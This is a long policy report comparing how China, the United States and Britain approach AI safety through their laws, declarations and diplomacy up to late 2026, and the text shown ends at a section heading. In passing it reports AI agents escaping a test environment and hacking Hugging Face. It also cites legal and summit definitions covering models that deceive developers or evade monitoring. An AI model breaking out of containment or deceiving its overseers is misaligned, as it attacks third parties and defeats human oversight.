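# Common ground on AI safety between China, the United States and the United Kingdom

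## The question, the three countries and the kinds of agreement

China, the United States and the United Kingdom have discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence since 2023, at summits, at the United Nations and in direct talks between governments. They have signed some of the same texts, split over others, and continued to write quite different rules at home. It is hard to tell how much they agree on, and it became harder in November 2026.

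On 19 November, in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping of China urged the United States to help keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump of the United States rejected global rules for it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Eleven days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Although Trump rejected global rules, he told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which drew on Reuters.

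### What each country brings

The United States has most of the leading laboratories and designs most of the chips. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that when Burnham wanted to know how fast the technology was moving, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned a call to the head of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. Chip design also gives the US government influence. Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in third countries full of chips designed by Nvidia, a Californian company, as AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* described, and the US government moved to restrict that practice in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Any agreement that limits frontier development would therefore restrict American firms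 most, and the US government also has the most to offer in exchange.

China is the nearest competitor to the United States. Its foreign ministry calls the two countries "two leading AI powers", which leaves out Britain. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can download, alter and run them. No one can recall a model once it has been released this way, so rules covering only the American laboratories would miss a good part of the problem. China also has its own convening project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi announced in July 2026 (Xiong, 2026, *Riding the wave of innovation*). The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents Chinese institutions working on AI safety in contacts abroad, including with foreign safety institutes.

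Britain has no comparable hold over models or chips. It has a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. The article uses a newer name for CAISI that includes the term "super intelligence". These figures leave out whatever else each government spends on AI security. Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and leads the G20 in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered to use that position to make Britain an "honest broker". This role depends on other governments wanting what Britain offers, and both the United States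 and China can decline.

### From communiqué to treaty

Agreements on AI can take several forms, which differ in how far they commit governments. The weakest is the communiqué, a summary that a group of governments issues at the end of a meeting. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes China and the United States but not Britain, provides an example of the language. The day before its leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired its senior officials' meeting, said that members had reached "an important consensus around AI-related issues", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). That wording could describe almost any agreement.

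A declaration requires a little more of governments, which must negotiate its wording and sign it, so a refusal to sign is informative too. It has political weight but no legal force. The best-known AI example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, on the risks of frontier AI, which all three countries signed. Declarations can be short and specific. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed that neither country would give AI control of nuclear weapons, as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

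A dialogue is a commitment to meet. Trump and Xi agreed to hold one on AI in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Dialogues lapse easily. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in 2024, but MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled. They advise using the new talks to exchange technical best practice, without negotiating anything.

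Unlike a dialogue, which meets on a schedule, a notification channel is used when something happens. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for serious AI incidents, which some observers compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Until they settle this, neither government could easily show that the other had failed to use the line.

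A technical standard specifies how to measure, test or manage something. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An international committee in which the standards bodies of all three countries take part developed it. Companies may ignore a standard until a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it. After that, it shapes their daily work, which few declarations can do. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

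A treaty is the strongest kind of agreement. States sign it and ratify it under their own constitutions, and international law binds them to it once it enters into force. The AI example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Britain and the United States signed it. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. The convention mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

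No known binding agreement on AI safety includes all three countries. Some older treaties bind all three and apply whatever tools a state uses. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids making biological weapons whether or not an AI model helped design them. But those treaties contain no rules for building, testing or releasing AI models. The planned Manchester Compact would not necessarily be binding, because "compact" has no fixed legal meaning and Burnham's office did not call it a treaty when announcing it.

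### Words, procedures and conduct

Ranking agreements from communiqué to treaty shows how formal the commitment is, which is a poor guide to its effect. An incident line that officials use once, at the right moment, could matter more than a treaty nobody ratifies. It is more useful to ask what an agreement changes, and it can change things at three levels.

Governments agree in words when they endorse the same sentence. They agree on procedure when they share a process or an institution, such as a recurring meeting, a phone line that somebody answers, or a test that both sides run in the same way. They agree in conduct when a government or its companies do something they would otherwise not have done, such as warning a rival about a dangerous failure or holding back a model.

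Each level needs its own evidence. For words, reading the texts is enough, with some care over translation. For procedures, the evidence is whether the meetings took place and who came. Conduct is the hardest to establish because it requires judging what would have happened without the agreement. A government that tests frontier models for its own reasons would do so even if it had not signed a declaration endorsing testing. Two governments may also behave alike without any agreement, but the similarity then lasts only as long as each has its own reasons to behave that way.

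By this test, agreement in November was uneven. Xi and Burnham used nearly the same words about human control, and Trump accepted some part of the idea. In procedure, the United States and China have their incident line, which does not include Britain. In conduct, the United States and China were partly at odds. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The chip rules arise from the two countries' rivalry and do not contradict anything either leader said about safety, but they show how little a statement about human control constrains policy in related areas.

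### Frontier AI, loss of control and misuse

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions in biology and operating a computer. Because the most capable models change over time, a 2023 declaration on frontier AI covers different systems in 2026, even though its wording is the same. Some laws define the category by the amount of computation used in training, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

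Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot reliably stop. The worry has grown because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If each generation does more of the work on its successor, the people in charge see and understand less of what goes into it. The end point, where AI improves itself with no human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement. AISI told Burnham in a letter that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, and it found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported.

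A person can misuse an AI system to do harm even when the system is under control. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, though investigators had not established who was behind it. Misuse is also a more awkward subject for rivals than loss of control. Each country gains if the other's laboratories keep their systems under control, but the person misusing a model may be a criminal whom both governments want to stop, or may work for one of them. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) described both interests, reporting that Washington and Beijing each want to stop the other from turning AI tools against them and to keep rogue systems from escaping control.

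"Human control", the phrase the three governments come closest to agreeing on, also has several meanings. Biden and Xi meant the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appeared in no written statement. Burnham means control over the development of AI itself, "at every level". A government could keep humans in control of all its missiles and still let its companies automate AI research.

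### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists distinguish AI safety (preventing accidents and loss of control) from AI security (preventing misuse and attack). Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). It appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, workplace safety, national security and cybersecurity, and the word beside it usually makes the meaning clear. When that word is "artificial intelligence", *anquan* could mean either safety or security.

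Xi's remark in Shenzhen, for example, was translated into English in two ways, neither of them a mistranslation. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), reports that he called on both countries to guard against 人工智能安全风险, the *anquan* risks of AI. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, translated this as "safety risks". EconoTimes wrote "security risks", as did Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which attributed the wording to Xinhua, the state news agency.

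Two governments can therefore sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Suppose they promise to report serious AI *anquan* incidents, and criminals then use a Chinese open-weight model to break into American hospitals. An official who took the word to mean "security" would expect a report, while one who took it to mean "safety" could answer that the model worked as its developer intended and that the matter belonged to the police. The vagueness lets talks begin before anyone has settled the scope, but the governments would then have to settle it during an incident.

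The problem is limited. Negotiators know about it and can avoid it by naming the events they mean, and the second half of Xi's sentence, on keeping AI under human control, already narrows the first. English usage also shifts. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the two names would be identical in a literal Chinese translation.

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, a term specialists reserve for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to use the term, but in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting only Trump uses it, while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence". An agreement on "SI incidents" therefore needs definitions of both "SI" and "incident".

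### Events from November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi agree in Lima to keep nuclear weapons under human control.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
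- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: Xi announces the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
- 25 September 2026: The White House announces the US–China AI dialogue and incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham sets out four guardrails for a Manchester Compact.
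- December 2026: G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami.

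## What the national strategies and laws say

Large companies that develop frontier models in California must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. Britain has no equivalent statute, although commentators often contrast a safety-minded Britain with an America that leaves its AI companies alone. That contrast mostly fits the two governments' speeches, but it fits their laws poorly. China has more binding national rules on AI than either country, but most of them concern what chatbots and image generators show the public and have little to do with loss of control.

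### Britain: testing without a law

In 2023, Britain's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak decided to study the dangers of frontier AI closely and put off legislating. A white paper that March left the oversight of AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition. The government later responded to comments on the white paper in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in which the responsible minister called this approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The safety work was mainly research. The government published an assessment of the risks of advanced AI and set up the institute that now tests frontier models.

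A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". According to the New Statesman, he also wanted to use light regulation and public investment to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies. By the time the summit opened, the United States had stricter rules. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* noted that Britain had no plans for a specific AI law.

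British ministers have since promised an AI law several times. In the week after the summit, Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, told the House of Commons that the government would "absolutely" bring forward a law but would not rush it, according to LBC's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. Officials had started drafting by the following spring, GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI* reported. Labour won the July 2024 election, and in its first King's Speech, which lists a government's planned bills, it said it would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". About 20 months later, there had been no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech*.

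When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, linked the risks of AI to national security and crime in his statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). The government also said that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. However, the new name is a poor guide to the institute's work, because its November 2026 letter to Burnham was largely about loss of control.

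The institute sees most frontier models before the public does, by agreement with the companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He added that ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. The access may make the government cautious. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said it was partly why Britain would want to stay in step with Washington.

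### Britain's October plan and the cyber bill

Pressure for a law grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October Narayan announced that the government would consider legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) explained that officials would also look at near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing harm. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government that same month as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

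The UK has so far come closest to legislating on AI safety with a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 regulations that protect essential services from cyberattack (UK government, *Summary of the Bill*). It would require operators of services such as hospitals and power networks to report serious attacks within 24 hours (IT Pro, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Asked in Parliament in March about failures of autonomous AI in critical infrastructure, Narayan pointed to the bill's ordinary reporting rules (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers evidently came to think those rules were not enough, because on 19 October they tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

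Critics disagree about what the clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a very broad power. She argues that if an energy company used an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and British ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to run tests and penalise it for refusing. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak. He says it would let the government gather information when the "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, which would leave near misses to voluntary reporting. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

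Both readings can be right, since a power may be broad but seldom available to officials. Secondary legislation will settle much of this. Smith also warns that regulation could leave Britain without access to new models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must account for its 7%, and the figure is weak evidence of the new clause's effect.

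Telecompaper reported that, as part of the October changes, the government would also restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the restriction covers what officials learn about AI incidents, Britain could share that information with the United States but not with China. The cyber law would then limit what Britain could contribute to any reporting scheme that included China.

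Parliament has been less willing than ministers to wait for stronger AI safety rules. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which listed ten gaps in the British rules. Among other things, it found no legal right to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no controls on models that companies use only internally, and no power to halt a release. The committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation gives the government no remedy when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments to the cyber bill on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

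Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. But ministers have rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, which argued that a switch could only work with international agreement on when to use it.

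On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. He conceded that the cyber bill did not fully deal with AI, and gave no timetable for anything further. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed. But Krasodomski notes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, and that Trump rejects global rules. If no agreement comes, Burnham will have to legislate without one or leave the companies under voluntary arrangements.

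### The United States: repeal, a plan and an accord

Biden's order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Developers had to tell the federal government that they were training such a model, how they protected its weights from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make developers report regularly, but never finalised it. Because Biden had acted by order and not through Congress, Trump could revoke the order alone, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

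Six months later the White House published its replacement, *America's AI Action Plan*. The title begins "Winning the Race", and most of the plan's more than 90 recommended actions concern faster innovation, data centres and exports. The plan also addresses risks from AI. It acknowledges that nobody understands well how frontier models produce their results, and recommends research into control and interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model). It also recommends that the government evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and that federal agencies prepare for AI incidents.

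The plan did not require developers to test models or report failures. This was its main break with Biden, since much of the research agenda survived. The US institute also survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from the title as the UK had done four months earlier. The plan sharply criticised international efforts, including those at the UN, the G7 and the G20, saying that too many had promoted burdensome regulation or let Chinese companies influence standards. Burnham wants to reach his agreement in the G20, one of the bodies the plan named.

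On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so if a company dismissed its AI auditor, no court could make it hire another, although a company that lied to customers about its compliance might still break consumer protection law. Financial accounting uses similar checks, but federal law requires listed companies to have an audit committee and an outside auditor, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison.

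This arrangement is closer to the British one than the two governments' language suggests, because both rely on companies' consent. The main difference is that British civil servants test the models themselves, while the accord adds private auditors to whatever testing CAISI does by agreement.

Trump objected to international rules in his speech to APEC leaders on 19 November. The Brazilian magazine Veja printed the passage in Portuguese in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump called "super intelligence" almost entirely positive, said that it has some negative elements which need great care, and concluded that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of it for that reason. He also promised not to allow measures that would control and stifle the technology.

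Trump objected to "globalist" rules, those made by or for the world, and did not exclude American rules or a deal between Washington and Beijing in that passage. He has also said that he does not mind guardrails. A minimal agreement with Xi would be consistent with these statements, but a G20 compact made under Britain's chairmanship would be much harder to reconcile with them unless its drafters presented it as something other than regulation.

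### The American laws that do bind

State laws regulate American AI companies even where federal law does not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models above the same 10^26 threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using models internally, which neither British nor Chinese law requires. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

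SB 53 also recognises loss of control in law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include losing control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

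The definition leaves gaps. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as loss of control under SB 53. Lawyers could argue over whether it counted as deception, which would depend on what the agents had done to their developer's monitoring and on whether the test exception applied. Miller's complaint about near misses in the British bill also applies to the California law.

New York's RAISE Act will place similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee compliance. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, a few states' laws now do much of what a national law would do to regulate the most important companies.

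The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so California's SB 53 binds companies unless a judge or Congress overrides it. Foreign negotiators might therefore find the US government unwilling to promise internationally what California already requires.

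### China: rules for services, guidance for loss of control

China regulated AI early and piece by piece. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the service needs official approval before launch. Under a 2024 technical document on the assessment, companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and use it to check for 31 kinds of risk. The list starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of personal rights.

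Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Rules on services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions, came into force on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft of these rules would have required a person to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. Cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours, compared with 24 hours under the British bill.

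These national duties carry penalties, and in one respect they are stricter than anything in the United States or Britain, because a company that fails the assessment cannot launch. But they protect the public and the state from the content a model generates. The generative AI rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

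China deals with that kind of danger mainly through guidance. A government standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and advised developers to keep a way to intervene in an emergency. It also warned that criminals could misuse open models. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, but standards committees draw on it, and regulators can make standards compulsory.

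Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's lead official on AI, gave an official account of how these pieces fit together in a speech at a UN meeting in Xi'an in August (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, Sun 2026). Sun quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control "at all times". The dangers he then named were attacks on critical infrastructure, misuse and malicious use, which are security problems in the English sense of the word. He listed the generative AI rules and the framework as China's achievements so far. China does not have a comprehensive AI law either, but Sun said it was accelerating research on AI legislation.

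China has taken a consistent position abroad. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for AI to remain under human control, for equal rights to develop it and for an international body within the UN framework, and it opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan, and added shared testing, the exchange of information about threats and support for open source. Xi's words to Trump in Shenzhen therefore repeated a position that China had held for three years and are not evidence that it moved towards anyone, though China did choose to raise the point with an American president again.

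Beijing has also rejected calls to slow AI development, and Sun's speech shows why. He put development first among his four themes and described safety and development as the two wings of a bird. China intends to enter "a new stage" of the intelligent economy by 2035. Sun also warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, and many developing countries would see a Western proposal to slow down as an attempt to do that.

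### The three sets of rules side by side

The table covers measures in force, plus the British bill and New York's coming law. It leaves out general law, such as data protection and product liability, which applies to AI companies in all three countries.

| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties before release | None specific to frontier AI | None at federal level; large developers in California must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Security assessment and filing for public generative AI services, mainly about content |
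| Incident reporting | Serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours under the bill; a duty for AI incidents under consideration | No federal duty; 15 days in California, 24 hours if people are in danger; 72 hours in New York from 2027 | General cybersecurity rules, with deadlines of one to four hours; no known separate duty for loss of control |
| Government testing | AISI, by agreement with developers | CAISI, by agreement with developers | Regulators check public services before launch |
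| Loss of control | Central to the prime minister's case; the bill would let officials gather information after an incident | A reportable incident in California if it causes death or injury; a research subject in the federal plan | A named risk in non-binding guidance |
| Open weights | No special rules | Federal plan encourages them | Official policy encourages them; guidance warns of misuse |
| Preferred international forum | G20 | Direct talks with China; opposed to global regulation | United Nations |

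The widest overlap is that no national law in any of the three countries governs how a company trains a frontier model or what it may do with one internally before release. The loss of control that worries AISI would probably begin during training or internal use. The closest existing rule, in California, only requires companies to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments.

The three countries' strategies and laws also omit restrictions on open weights. Washington and Beijing both promote open weights because each wants developers around the world to build on its models. Britain has few such models to promote, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among the ten gaps it identified. An agreement to restrict open weights would require the United States and China to reverse their policies, whereas most of Burnham's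 proposals would only add to what they already do.

Economic growth is also the first priority, or close to it, in all three countries. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* calls AI "a key driver of economic strength and hard power", which would fit easily into the American plan. Some legislators in both London and Washington want much stricter limits on AI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) compares a British private member's bill to prohibit superintelligent systems with a similar American proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The British bill lacks government support and is unlikely to pass.

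Incident reporting is a more hopeful area of overlap. California requires it, New York soon will, Britain is considering it, and China has a working system for cybersecurity incidents that it could extend. These schemes have different triggers and deadlines, and their reports go to different offices, but they give officials in each country a reason to define an AI incident. The US–China incident channel needs the same definition. The countries' preferred forums are hard to combine because China wants universal rules made at the UN, Britain wants an agreement among twenty large economies, and Trump objects to any global regulation.

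### From paper to conduct

Some of these documents have already proved unreliable as predictions. The King's Speech of July 2024 suggested that Britain would have a frontier AI law by now, but it has none. The British government sees nearly all Western models before release, although no statute gives it that access. The American plan supports government evaluation of frontier models, yet the US government gives CAISI far less money than the British government gives AISI. China's published rules set out what a company must submit, but outsiders know much less about how officials use their discretion to approve or refuse a model.

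A strategy document also cannot show why a company behaves as it does. An American laboratory that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it might do so because of SB 53, because it signed the accord, because AISI asked, or because its own policy required it before any of these existed. A Chinese laboratory may follow the safety framework closely or hardly at all, and the text would not show which.

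Records of what companies report would be better evidence. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. This may be the first official count in any of the three countries of how often developers seriously lose control of frontier models, but it will include only incidents that meet the law's definition and that companies report honestly.

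## Which declarations each country has signed or refused

China, the United States and the United Kingdom all joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. China did not sign the government texts at the next summit, in Seoul, and the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign at the following one, in Paris. In September 2026 about 20 countries appealed for control of frontier AI, but none of the three was among the first signatories.

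The count is accurate but easy to misread. A signature shows that a government found the text acceptable when it signed. A missing signature is harder to interpret, because the government may have refused, may not have been asked, or may have agreed with the text but not signed for other reasons. In the table, "not on the list" means only that the country does not appear on the official list of participants.

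| Text | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley chair's statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | Named as a participant | Named as a participant | Not on the list |
| US-led UN General Assembly resolution, 2024 | Part of the consensus | Part of the consensus | Part of the consensus |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Not on the list |
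| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Attended the summit; not on the list |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 (companies only) | Government co-hosted the summit | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others; Nvidia from 2025 | Zhipu.ai; MiniMax and 01.ai from 2025 |
| China-led UN General Assembly resolution, 2024 | Part of the consensus | Part of the consensus | Part of the consensus |
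| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |

The table leaves out the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the 2025 UN resolution that created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, the later vote on the panel's members, and the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva. It also leaves out military AI, which has its own summits (REAIM) and UN votes on autonomous weapons. Britain and the United States have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and China has not, but the convention is a treaty rather than a declaration.

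### Bletchley: agreement on the danger

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments recognised that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", which could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China, the United States and Britain thus accepted in writing, three years before the Shenzhen meeting, that loss of control was a real risk.

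The governments promised much less about what to do. They agreed to study the risks together and to build their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. A government could keep almost all of these promises without changing anything, except for those to keep talking and to meet again in 2024.

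Each country had its own reasons to join. The UK government (2023) presented the declaration as a shared understanding of frontier AI and of the need for governments to work together, and stressed that it had brought the leading AI nations together for the first time. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that a Chinese vice-minister told the summit China was willing to increase "dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" and to contribute to an international mechanism with global participation. China had called for much the same in its governance initiative two weeks earlier. Joining was easy for the United States because President Biden's executive order already required more of American developers than the declaration did.

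On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed who should test frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. It is a chair's statement, the host's own summary of a session, so nobody signed it. China is not on the list, which shows that it was already missing from the more practical work one day after joining the declaration.

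### Seoul: more detail, without China

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. On the first day, leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration (full text in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The British chair had named the same ten countries and the EU in the testing statement at Bletchley. In an annex, the leaders said they intended to work together on the science of AI safety. This might include sharing information about models, tracking incidents and building tests jointly, but they did not promise any of these.

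On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, which describes dangerous capabilities in more detail than any other summit text in the table. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could "evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

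Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined that day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But China is not on the list of signatories, and the announcement gave no reason.

The leaders' text commits its signatories to promote "democratic values" and supports a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Both probably made China less willing to sign. This explains less about the ministers' statement, which does not mention democratic values. The ministers planned to share test data between their safety institutes and to promote outside evaluation of models developed in their own countries. Either plan could have deterred China, but that is a guess.

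### Paris: Britain and the United States stay out

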